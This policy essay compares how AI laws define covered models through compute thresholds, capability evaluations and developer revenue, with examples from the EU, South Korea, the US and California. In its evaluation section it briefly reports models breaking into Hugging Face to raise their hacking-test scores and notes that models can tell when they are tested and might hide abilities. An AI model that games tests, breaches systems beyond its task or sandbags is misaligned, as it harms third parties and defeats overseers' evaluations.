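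Only the either-or rule covers E. A law that applies only above a large amount of compute will miss a small specialised model, whatever its other criteria. But someone has to find out that E is dangerous, and the rule doesn't specify who. At an invented price of $100,000 per test, testing the 324 models that Epoch AI knew of above 10^23 operations would cost about $32 million. The law could instead rely on developers to report what they know about their own models, but a small developer would then have a good reason not to check whether its model is dangerous.

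The screen followed by a test puts no harmless model under the full duties. The table understates the burden of this rule, because the developers of five models have to run the test and three of those models turn out to be harmless. The table also assumes that the test is always right.

### When a fallible test should release a model

A test that sometimes misses dangerous models can still be useful, depending on how many of the models above the threshold are dangerous. Suppose 100 models exceed the threshold, the full duties cost $1 million per model, and applying them to a dangerous model avoids a loss of $100 million. Suppose also that the test misses one dangerous model in ten and never flags a harmless one.

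If one of the 100 models is dangerous, the test saves about $99 million in duties and leaves an expected loss of $10 million. The test is worth using if it costs less than about $890,000 per model.

If ten of the 100 models are dangerous, the test saves $91 million in duties but misses one dangerous model, which causes a loss of $100 million. It would be better to apply the full duties to every model, even if the test were free. A test that missed only one dangerous model in twenty would be worth up to about $400,000 per model.

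This is a reason to treat models differently at different levels of compute. If 1% of models are dangerous at 10^25 operations and 10% at 10^26, as in the earlier invented illustration, and the test is the weaker one, a law should lift the full duties from a model near 10^25 that passes the test, but not from one near 10^26. The example also leaves out duties during training, which have to apply before any test result is available.

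The law also needs a default for when tests give unclear results. Suppose two laws both use 10^25 operations and a judgement of capability, but place the burden of proof on different parties. If evaluators can't agree whether D is dangerous, the full duties don't apply to D under the law that requires the regulator to show danger, but they do apply under the law that requires D's developer to show safety.

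### How the EU combines its criteria

The EU AI Act places that burden on the developer. It also lets the regulator add models below the compute threshold, which makes it the most complete example of a combined rule in force. A hypothetical company that plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations illustrates the procedure.

The basic legal test in Article 51 is capability. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators are to evaluate these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. A company can't apply this test before it trains the model, and even afterwards it may know little about what its rivals' best models can do.

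The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, so regulators can classify it before evaluating those capabilities directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes passing this threshold as sufficient but not necessary for classification. Under the interim definition in Executive Order 14110, by contrast, passing 10^26 operations was both necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model, so one below that threshold was not covered.

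The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25, and include the information that shows this. Under Article 52, it may also attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

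The company's most persuasive argument would be test results showing that its model falls well short of the best ones, but if it gives notice before training, it has only forecasts. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Because a presumption holds until someone disproves it, the company should expect to have to meet the extra duties while it waits.

For models that the presumption doesn't reach, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientific experts. It may designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the basic test. Annex XIII lists seven matters that it has to consider:

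- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or related measures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, including the number of business users
- the number of registered end users

The developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

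It is unconfirmed whether any developer has successfully rebutted the presumption or whether the Commission has designated a model. Outsiders could have trouble seeing a successful rebuttal, because it would keep the model off the public list and the supporting evidence would probably contain trade secrets. They should notice a designation more easily.

In the six-model example, the presumption initially covers A, B, C, D and F, and successful rebuttals could release B, D and F. The Commission couldn't add E, because it can designate only general-purpose models and E is specialised. So at best, the European procedure gives the same result as the 10^25 screen with a perfect test. At worst, the Commission rejects every rebuttal and the result is the same as under a plain 10^25 threshold, with two hits, one miss and three harmless models in scope.

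How close the rule comes to the best result depends largely on how strictly the Commission reads the word "exceptionally". When few models had passed 10^25 operations, nearly all of them were among the most advanced, so a strict reading made sense. As the number grows into the dozens, more of them will be well behind the leaders, and a developer could reasonably say that its case is no longer exceptional. The Commission could accept more rebuttals or raise the threshold. Accepting rebuttals takes more work per model but keeps a dangerous model like C in scope, whereas a higher threshold might exclude C along with D.

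It is less clear that rebuttal would work for models that become outdated later, as GPT-4 has. Under Article 52, developers present their arguments with the notification, and developers of models that the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment. It is therefore unclear how a model covered by the presumption would leave the scope after its rivals overtook it.

### Weighing several factors at once

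Annex XIII gives the Commission a list of criteria without weights. A law could instead assign points for each criterion and cover models whose points exceed a set total. A strong result on one criterion could then make up for a weak result on another, which isn't possible under a rule that requires a model to meet two conditions.

Suppose that a model gets one point for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^23 operations, one point for a large developer and two points for failing a safety test, with coverage above four points:

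score = log10(training compute / 10^23) + 1 if large + 2 if dangerous

| Model | Points for compute | Points for size | Points for danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| B | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| C | 2.7 | 1 | 2 | 5.7 |
| D | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| F | 3.3 | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |

This law covers A, C and F, the same models as the much simpler rule that requires 10^25 operations and a large developer. If danger is worth five points and coverage starts above 4.5, the score selects A, C and E without error. But then the points for danger decide every case, so the formula is effectively a capability test. It also works only because the person choosing the weights already knew which models were dangerous.

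Training compute follows from the number of parameters and training tokens, so a score that awarded points for all three would count much the same fact several times. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* defends partly redundant measures as backups. Backups are useful when one measure is missing or looks wrong, but that is a poor reason to add the measures together.

Judgement without fixed weights avoids some of this but is less predictable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might treat training compute as one of several indicators, for example of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. A judge can weigh facts this way after an accident, but a company deciding whether to hire an evaluation team before it trains a model needs a more predictable rule.

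### Which kind of criterion to add

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, sorts scope criteria into four kinds and gives an example of each from other areas of law:

| Kind | Example for AI | Comparison from other law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain US injury records |
| Cost | Compute used to develop the model | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on their type, need a permit |
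| Model | Results on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU places extra duties on the largest online platforms |

Placing compute under cost rather than under the model is useful because it treats compute as a measure of what a developer put in, without assuming anything about the result. It also helps explain why SB 1047's final definition gained so little from its second condition, since both conditions measured cost. A criterion that measures something other than cost is more likely to distinguish between models that compute can't.

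By default, the report advises lawmakers to choose the kind of criterion that matches the policy's purpose. For example, they can use a measure of the developer if they want to spare start-ups, or test results if they fear a particular misuse. The report advises against using compute alone and suggests that lawmakers use it as a cheap first filter, if they use it at all. Some commenters on an earlier draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who addressed them agreed that they have significant flaws.

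The report then adds three practical considerations: when a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can know compute sooner, because test results require a finished model and evidence of its effects on the public requires its release. Outsiders may be able to repeat a safety test, but checking compute may require access to records of the machines. A rule may achieve little if a company alone decides whether the rule applies to it, and the report gives an earlier AI rule in New York as an example.

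Because of these differences in timing, the way a law combines the criteria determines which companies know early whether they are in scope. Suppose a law covers a model only if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations and has a dangerous capability. A company planning a smaller run knows at once that it is out of scope, but a company planning a larger one has to wait for test results. If either criterion is enough, the company with the larger run knows at once that it is in scope, and the company with the smaller run has to wait.

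How to combine compute with a second criterion depends on the law's purpose. If a law requires developers to secure their training runs, high compute has to be sufficient by itself to trigger the duty, or at least has to create a presumption that the duty applies. If the law is mainly meant to reassure small developers, it is better to make high compute a necessary condition, because they can then rule themselves out without testing anything.

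### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea makes compute a necessary condition. Its AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in the details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act places safety duties on developers of "high-performance" AI, and Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, lists three conditions that such AI has to meet:

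- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations
- it represents state-of-the-art technology
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights

Its developer has to manage risks throughout the system's life, update its risk assessments every quarter and report safety incidents within 24 hours.

An earlier draft, from September 2025, also combined compute with other criteria but left more to the government. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) says the draft required 10^26 operations and compliance with further criteria, which the Minister of Science and ICT would publish after considering the state of the technology and the degree of risk.

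In the six-model example, the rule in force covers A at most. B and F pass the compute threshold but are harmless, so they shouldn't meet the risk condition. C and E are dangerous but fall below the compute threshold. The extra conditions remove the needless coverage of a plain 10^26 threshold, but the rule still misses C and E.

The condition about state-of-the-art technology also removes old models from the Act's scope as better ones appear, which the European rule does less clearly. But a model can remain dangerous after it has been surpassed. Even if model A could still help someone attack a power grid two years after its release, its developer could argue that the Act no longer applied to it.

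The South Korean government believed that no existing model, at home or abroad, met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But Epoch AI's compute estimate for xAI's Grok-3 was more than four times the Korean threshold. Officials may have doubted that estimate, or thought the model was no longer state of the art or not risky enough. An outsider can't tell which of the three conditions kept a model out, whereas any disagreement over a compute threshold alone would be about one number.

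Industry has also contested the wording. In August 2026, BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to the ministry's draft notice on how developers should carry out their safety duties. In its *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), BSA objects that the draft counts all training-related computation but lets developers leave out operations that made no "substantial contribution" to performance, without defining the phrase. The draft also doesn't define the "substantial modification" that makes another company responsible for a model.

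BSA gives a good reason to care about that gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^24 in fine-tuning, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. If the other conditions hold and the fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, the second company takes on all the duties, including those concerning training it had no part in. The first company has none, because its model stayed below the threshold. BSA wants the second company's duties limited to the risks its changes create.

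BSA does not ask the ministry to define state-of-the-art technology. That may be an oversight, but its members have little reason to clarify a condition that can only keep their models out of scope. BSA wants the ministry to postpone the notice while an official review group, which includes BSA, considers changes to the Act. It expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right standard.

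### What a dispute costs, and who pays for it

A more precise rule gives companies more to dispute, and the effect of a delay depends on whether the duties apply during the dispute. In the EU, a model stays in scope until the Commission accepts a rebuttal, so delay costs the developer money. In South Korea, a developer that reads the three conditions narrowly can skip the safety duties until the ministry orders it to comply, and the public goes without whatever protection the duties would have given in the meantime.

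Suppose each kind of dispute lasts nine months. In Europe, the developer of a harmless model might spend $1 million on duties it never needed to perform. In South Korea, a dangerous model might go without a proper risk assessment while most of its customers start using the model. Using the earlier example's figures, one Korean mistake would cost as much as a hundred European ones.

That favours a presumption for duties that a developer can afford and later drop, such as evaluations and reports. The argument is weaker for a permit, because nine months off the market could ruin a start-up whose model was harmless. The size of the fine also affects how hard companies fight. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover, while Eichen puts the maximum Korean fine at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, after a one-year grace period. A large company might find it cheaper to risk the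 Korean fine than to pay lawyers to argue over what "state of the art" means.

Lawmakers could easily fix the European procedure by giving the Commission a deadline, say 60 days, to answer a rebuttal, and by letting developers submit new evidence after training. The Korean rule is harder to fix because the ministry would have to define state-of-the-art technology in a way that developers could apply before training a model, and the obvious candidate is a number of operations.

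## Adding capability criteria

A law can also define the models it covers by what they can do. If testers see a model break into a well-defended computer, regulators don't have to infer that ability from the size of its training run. They only have to estimate how much risk the ability creates.

### What a usable criterion specifies

A phrase like "advanced cyber capability" is too vague to determine which models qualify. OpenAI's internal safety policy is more specific. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model reaches the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can potentially find and exploit previously unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has placed in that category.

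That description may be good enough for a company judging its own models, since its staff can discuss and decide borderline cases. A law that copied it would leave much unspecified. The table lists what the law would have to add, with an invented clause for each element.

| Element | What it settles | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model must do, with which tools and how much help | Find and exploit unknown flaws in fully updated software, without hints |
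| Score | How often it must succeed | In at least 3 of 20 listed programs |
| Effort | How hard testers try to draw the ability out | Up to 500 attempts per program and 200 hours of engineers' time |
| Tester | Who runs the test and who chooses them | A laboratory that the regulator assigns |
| Date | Which version counts, and for how long | The version meant for release, tested within the previous 60 days and again after a major update |

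The easiest element of a capability criterion to forget is how much effort testers must put into drawing out the capability. Most commercial models refuse to help with hacking, so a tester who only asks for help will record a low score. But a thief with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away in a few days. If the law is meant to guard against theft, testers need a version without refusals, which only the developer can easily supply.

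The date matters because a model's abilities can change after a test. Its developer may connect it to better tools, and users find prompts the testers didn't think of. The task can also become outdated, since a flaw is no longer unknown once someone publishes it.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), distinguish thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold concerns the resources that go into a model, a capability threshold what the model can do, and a risk threshold the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size.

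Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give compute, capability and risk thresholds different functions. Compute serves as the initial filter. Capability thresholds should guide most decisions about a particular model, such as whether it needs stronger safeguards before release. Risk thresholds justify the level at which a capability threshold is set. In principle, risk thresholds are the best basis for a decision because the goal is to limit harm. Koessler and colleagues don't recommend relying on them directly yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

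An invented example shows how a risk threshold turns into a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept at most one chance in 1,000 per year that a model leads to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. Suppose also that 200 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, that the developer's safeguards stop all but 1% of them, and that one successful break-in out of 50 does that much damage. If s is the chance that a group with the model's full help breaks in, the expected number of such attacks per year is:

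200 × 0.01 × s × 0.02 = 0.04 s

To keep this below 0.001, s has to be below the capability threshold of 2.5%. Testers can try to measure s, but officials have to guess the other numbers, including the number of groups. If there are 2,000 groups instead of 200, the threshold falls to 0.25%. So a capability threshold can look much more exact than the reasoning behind it.

The safeguards matter even more. If somebody steals the weights, the safeguards no longer stop anyone, and with 200 groups the threshold drops to 0.025%. A criterion that decides scope should probably ignore safeguards, because covered developers are usually required to have adequate ones. If a law exempted models that already had them, their developers would no longer be required to keep them.

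### Why evaluations make awkward scope tests

Capability test results come too late to trigger duties that apply during training. Officials may also prefer to test late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the White House discussed its own testing scheme with companies in August 2026, it encouraged them to share models as close to release as possible. Late testing can be more accurate, since an early version may lack abilities that the final one has, but it leaves the developer holding a possibly dangerous model for months before anyone classifies it. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's models caused the damage during a test of hacking ability. A rule that applied only after the test result could not have required OpenAI to run that test securely.

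Developers can test partly trained models, but they need a rule for when to do so. Although Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 was built around capability, it used a form of compute to set the timing, calling for a new assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold.

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A single success is enough to show that the model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't concluded that the model needed stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. It applied them anyway, saying that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger as it had for earlier models. In 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the critical threshold. Both companies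 treated doubt as a reason for caution, and a law that places the burden of proof on the developer has the same effect.

Showing that a model's success rate is low has a minimum cost, because it takes many attempts. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3 / n. To show that s is below 2.5% in the example above, they need about 120 straight failures, which would cost $60,000 at $500 per attempt. They need 1,200 failures to show that it is below 0.25%, and 12,000, at a cost of $6 million, to show that it is below 0.025%. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test of 100 attempts would find no successes 90% of the time, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

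Testers also lack a standard way to run an evaluation, and the method they choose can decide the result. In February 2025, Anthropic reported two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 489 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The model solved 63.7% with a simple setup and 70.3% when it produced several solutions to each task and a scoring procedure picked the best. A law with a 65% threshold would have covered the model under the second setup but not the first, and few legislators would think to specify the setup.

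Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic tested its models on Cybench, a collection of tasks from hacking competitions, giving them ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, solved 76.5%. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a regulator can't use the benchmark to tell which of them is more dangerous, and a law that named the benchmark would need amending. Keeping the questions secret helps, because developers can't train on them, but models will eventually score close to 100% on a secret test as well.

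Finally, a model may recognise that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. The results show that a model inclined to hide its abilities could often tell when it was being tested, though they don't show that models do hide them. A low score on a capability test therefore deserves less trust than a high one.

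High scores can be unreliable too. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so to raise their scores on a hacking test, although breaking into a real company arguably demonstrates the ability the test was meant to measure. Overall, though, these problems make evaluations better for bringing models into a law's scope than for excluding them.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States now has a federal scheme that defines the models it covers by capability and has no compute threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

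Before sharing such a model with other "trusted partners", a developer can voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government select these partners together. The government's access can therefore come well before public release. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes the final decision. The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but doesn't need their agreement. The order is a little unclear about what the director decides. It refers to determining "the threshold", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, that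 covers only the level of the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also covering the classification of individual models. That seems the likelier intention, since the order names nobody else to classify them.

On that reading, one official both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside could catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out independent assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. This would address the worry about errors quite well, but a developer still wouldn't know in advance what standard its model had to meet.

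The order is public, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines "covered frontier model" beyond the reference to cyber capability. The benchmarking process is secret, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also secret. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

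There is a decent reason to keep the test secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. But she criticizes the scheme because smaller companies and outside researchers can't learn where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order also doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

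The order doesn't classify the voluntary framework, which contains the rules for taking part, but the White House has declined to publish it. The framework was complete by the deadline at the start of August, yet on 13 October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Outsiders rely on people who attended briefings, who told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either quality. If so, it differs from the order, which mentions only cyber capability and doesn't distinguish closed models from open ones. The exemption for open models may not last, because *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at a briefing that they were considering including them.

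Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the secret AI review framework, while companies not invited to the August briefing did not know its contents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. The usual complaint about incumbents is that strict public rules may favour large companies because they can afford to comply, but a secret rule favours any company that has read it.

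The order gives developers no way to appeal a classification. It also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, though a company might still have grounds to sue under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, adds that the order sets no deadline for officials to respond, and that developers can do little to challenge a classification when the record is classified and the standard is undefined. A developer that disagrees can decline to take part.

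The best-known government actions came before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch around 8 July.

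The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes much of this administration's agenda, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It has a point about pressure, since a company that has watched the government take a rival's models off the market will hesitate to refuse a request. But these episodes provide very little evidence about the benchmark, because officials acted case by case and the deadline for the benchmark was still weeks away. No public evidence shows whether its threshold is sensible, how many models exceed it, or whether the NSA's director has ever found that a model falls below it.

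Outsiders have also lost a source they could have checked it against. Gizmodo notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, used to publish information about models' capabilities. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House told the office to stop publishing its evaluations, although the testing continues.

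On the five elements in the table above, the order names a broad field of ability instead of a task and puts government agencies in charge of the test. The score and the effort are secret, and the date depends on when a developer chooses to come forward. This may work in a voluntary scheme, where a developer can ask officials whether its model qualifies, but it would be indefensible in a law with fines, because a company could break a rule it had no way to read.

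### Whether capability can replace compute

The case for dropping compute altogether is that a capability criterion continues to cover the models it targets as training methods improve, and gives developers no reason to stop training just below a compute threshold. The order's supporters could add that the order is about hacking, and that a hacking benchmark should identify models that are good at hacking better than training compute does.

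Capability criteria are difficult to apply because someone must first decide which models to test. Hugging Face alone hosts more than a million, most of them variations on other models. Testing a million at $100,000 each would cost $100 billion. Any real scheme therefore has a rule, written or unwritten, for selecting which models to test.

Under Executive Order 14409, even a good benchmark can classify only the models that developers volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are narrow. The most predictable gap is in coverage of foreign models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist says the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China.

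Companies have also been asking for clarity about whether models still in development are likely to fall under the framework. They can't use a benchmark, whether classified or public, to find this out before training.

De Mooy proposes keeping the tests classified but first screening models against a public threshold, based on either compute or capability, that officials would update over time. She cites export control as a precedent, since for decades the American government published the encryption key lengths and computer hardware performance levels that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

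The comparison with encryption works better for a compute screen than for a capability screen. An engineer can read the length of an encryption key off the design, just as a developer can work out training compute from the planned size of the model and its data. With a compute screen, developers can therefore know before training whether to expect a test. A public list of worrying cyber abilities would be useful for showing companies what officials care about, but a developer would have to build and test the model to know whether it had them.

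Because compute is an imperfect measure of capability, a dangerous model below a compute screen could still go untested. That is a reason to set the screen low and let officials bring in smaller models on specific grounds, as the European Commission can. It is a weak reason to have no screen, since a rule that relies on developers to volunteer can miss dangerous models of any size.

### Cheaper substitutes

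A regulator that can't afford full evaluations might use public benchmark results, which cost it almost nothing. Several organisations combine many benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best explain the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

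A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%. A benchmark is less useful for comparing models far above its difficulty. With the same slope, models 40 and 50 points above it should score 98.2% and 99.3%, and a few mistakes could hide that difference. An index can add harder benchmarks as models improve, so it can track progress for longer than any single test.

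The index's main weakness as a legal criterion is that it measures general ability. Suppose it is a simple average of 20 benchmarks, one of which tests hacking. Two models score 50% on the other 19, but one scores 20% on hacking and the other 90%. Their averages are 48.5% and 52%, so the index barely separates a poor hacker from an excellent one. General ability and hacking skill usually rise together, so the index is still better than nothing. However, a specialised biology model may have no score on it.

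Capability criteria also have practical problems. Public results tend to appear after release, too late to trigger duties that apply earlier. The organisation that runs a capability index can change which benchmarks it includes, and adding new ones can shift the scores of older models. A statute could specify one edition of the index, but models would soon score too high for that edition to distinguish between them.

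Comparison with a reference model is more promising. A law could cover any model that matches a named older model on a fixed set of tasks. The state Senate's version of SB 1047 would have done something similar, using models trained on 10^26 operations in 2024 as the reference. The tasks can relate to the feared harm, and the regulator can run both models with the same tools and number of attempts, which removes much of the dispute about method. However, the regulator needs a working copy of the reference model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

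Chance can still affect whether a model is covered. Suppose the reference model can solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind, and the regulator tests it and an equally good new model on 100 of them. If their errors are independent, their scores will typically differ by around 7 points. Under a rule that covers only models scoring at least as high as the reference, the new model would fall outside the rule almost half the time. If the rule also covers models up to 10 points below the reference, this would happen only about 7% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, a margin of about 3 points works nearly as well.

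The choice of reference model matters more than how the comparison is calculated. A fixed reference suits a law about a particular danger, because any model that can do what the reference could do stays in scope. Many definitions of a frontier model use a moving reference instead. The Center for American Progress, for instance, describes frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced models. A moving reference has the same drawback as South Korea's state-of-the-art condition, because a model can leave the category without becoming any safer.

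A law could also rely on the developer's judgement and cover any model that the company has placed above a danger threshold in its safety policy, as OpenAI did with Astra. This costs the regulator nothing and draws on the people who know the model best. But companies write these policies and can change them. If they could avoid legal duties by classifying models vaguely, we should expect their policies to become vaguer. A regulator could use such a classification to bring a model into scope, but it would be unwise to treat the lack of one as evidence that a model is safe.

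## Adding developer size and spending

Lawmakers can also use revenue or spending to decide which companies a law covers. Officials can check both in a company's accounts without testing its models. These figures don't show whether a model is dangerous, and American lawmakers have mostly used them to identify developers that can afford an audit.

### What a size test adds and what it misses

A size test exempts companies for which fixed duties would be a heavy burden. At the hypothetical compliance cost used earlier, $2.5 million a year for a developer with one model, a company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 12.5% of it on compliance, while a company with $500 million would spend 0.5%. Training compute can't distinguish these companies, because the smaller one may have used an investor's money to buy the same chips that the larger one bought out of profits.

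A threshold based on developer size can also cover a whole company, including conduct that has little to do with any one model. For example, a whistleblower channel protects employees whichever model they are worried about.

A size test misses small firms with dangerous models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill based on compute and training cost, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. His criticism applies more strongly to revenue, which has no direct connection with what a model can do.

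Exempting small firms also removes duties that are worth performing but that the firms can't afford. Suppose a small firm's model has a 5% chance of being a target, and that covering a target avoids a loss of $100 million. The duty then avoids an expected loss of $5 million, twice its cost of $2.5 million, even if paying for it would bankrupt the firm. The government could pay for the evaluation or do it itself. American bills have mostly exempted small firms or given them lighter duties instead.

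### From the cost of a model to the revenue of a company

SB 1047's financial condition applied to the training run, not the company. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was covered only if their cost would have exceeded $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company using its own chips also had to apply the rental price, so lower costs from owning hardware would not have exempted it. But a start-up with one wealthy backer that trained such a model would have had the same duties as Google, including getting a yearly outside audit and maintaining the ability to shut the model down.

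SB 53 originally had no financial condition. The version that went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 covered anyone who had trained a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations. The committee added a requirement of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among 13 changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Another change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. So the $500 million figure looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate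 of what a company can afford.

The revenue condition also changed its function. In July it would have freed smaller developers from the bill entirely, whereas the final law gives them lighter duties. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law has two tiers:

- A "frontier developer" has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.
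- A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The short report gives only a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. None of this shows whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. A small developer can therefore fully comply without anyone assessing that danger, and the state may learn of a problem only from an incident report.

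A less noticed change in September, to which models the law covers, may matter more than the revenue figure. In the July version, a single model above 10^26 operations made its developer a "large developer", and the duties then extended to its foundation models generally, though it could leave out harmless ones if it explained why. The final law covers only models that are themselves above the threshold. McCandlish says that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. If so, the July version would still have required Anthropic to report on them, as long as it had trained one model above the threshold.

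CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier laws by a Washington think tank, describes an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that covered models above 10^26 operations costing at least $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost at least $5 million. Without that minimum, the act could have covered anyone who spent a few hundred dollars making a small copy of a very large open model. The final version dropped distillation and adopted California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so it no longer covers small distilled models, however capable.

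Illinois has since approved SB 315. CSIS groups it with the other two laws as a light set of requirements, but names only New York and Massachusetts, where a bill is pending, as having copied California's thresholds. The clearer difference is that Illinois requires outside evaluation, which California and New York both considered and dropped. Hiring an evaluator costs much more than publishing a web page with a release date, as California's lower tier requires, so a size condition saves small firms more in Illinois than it does in that tier.

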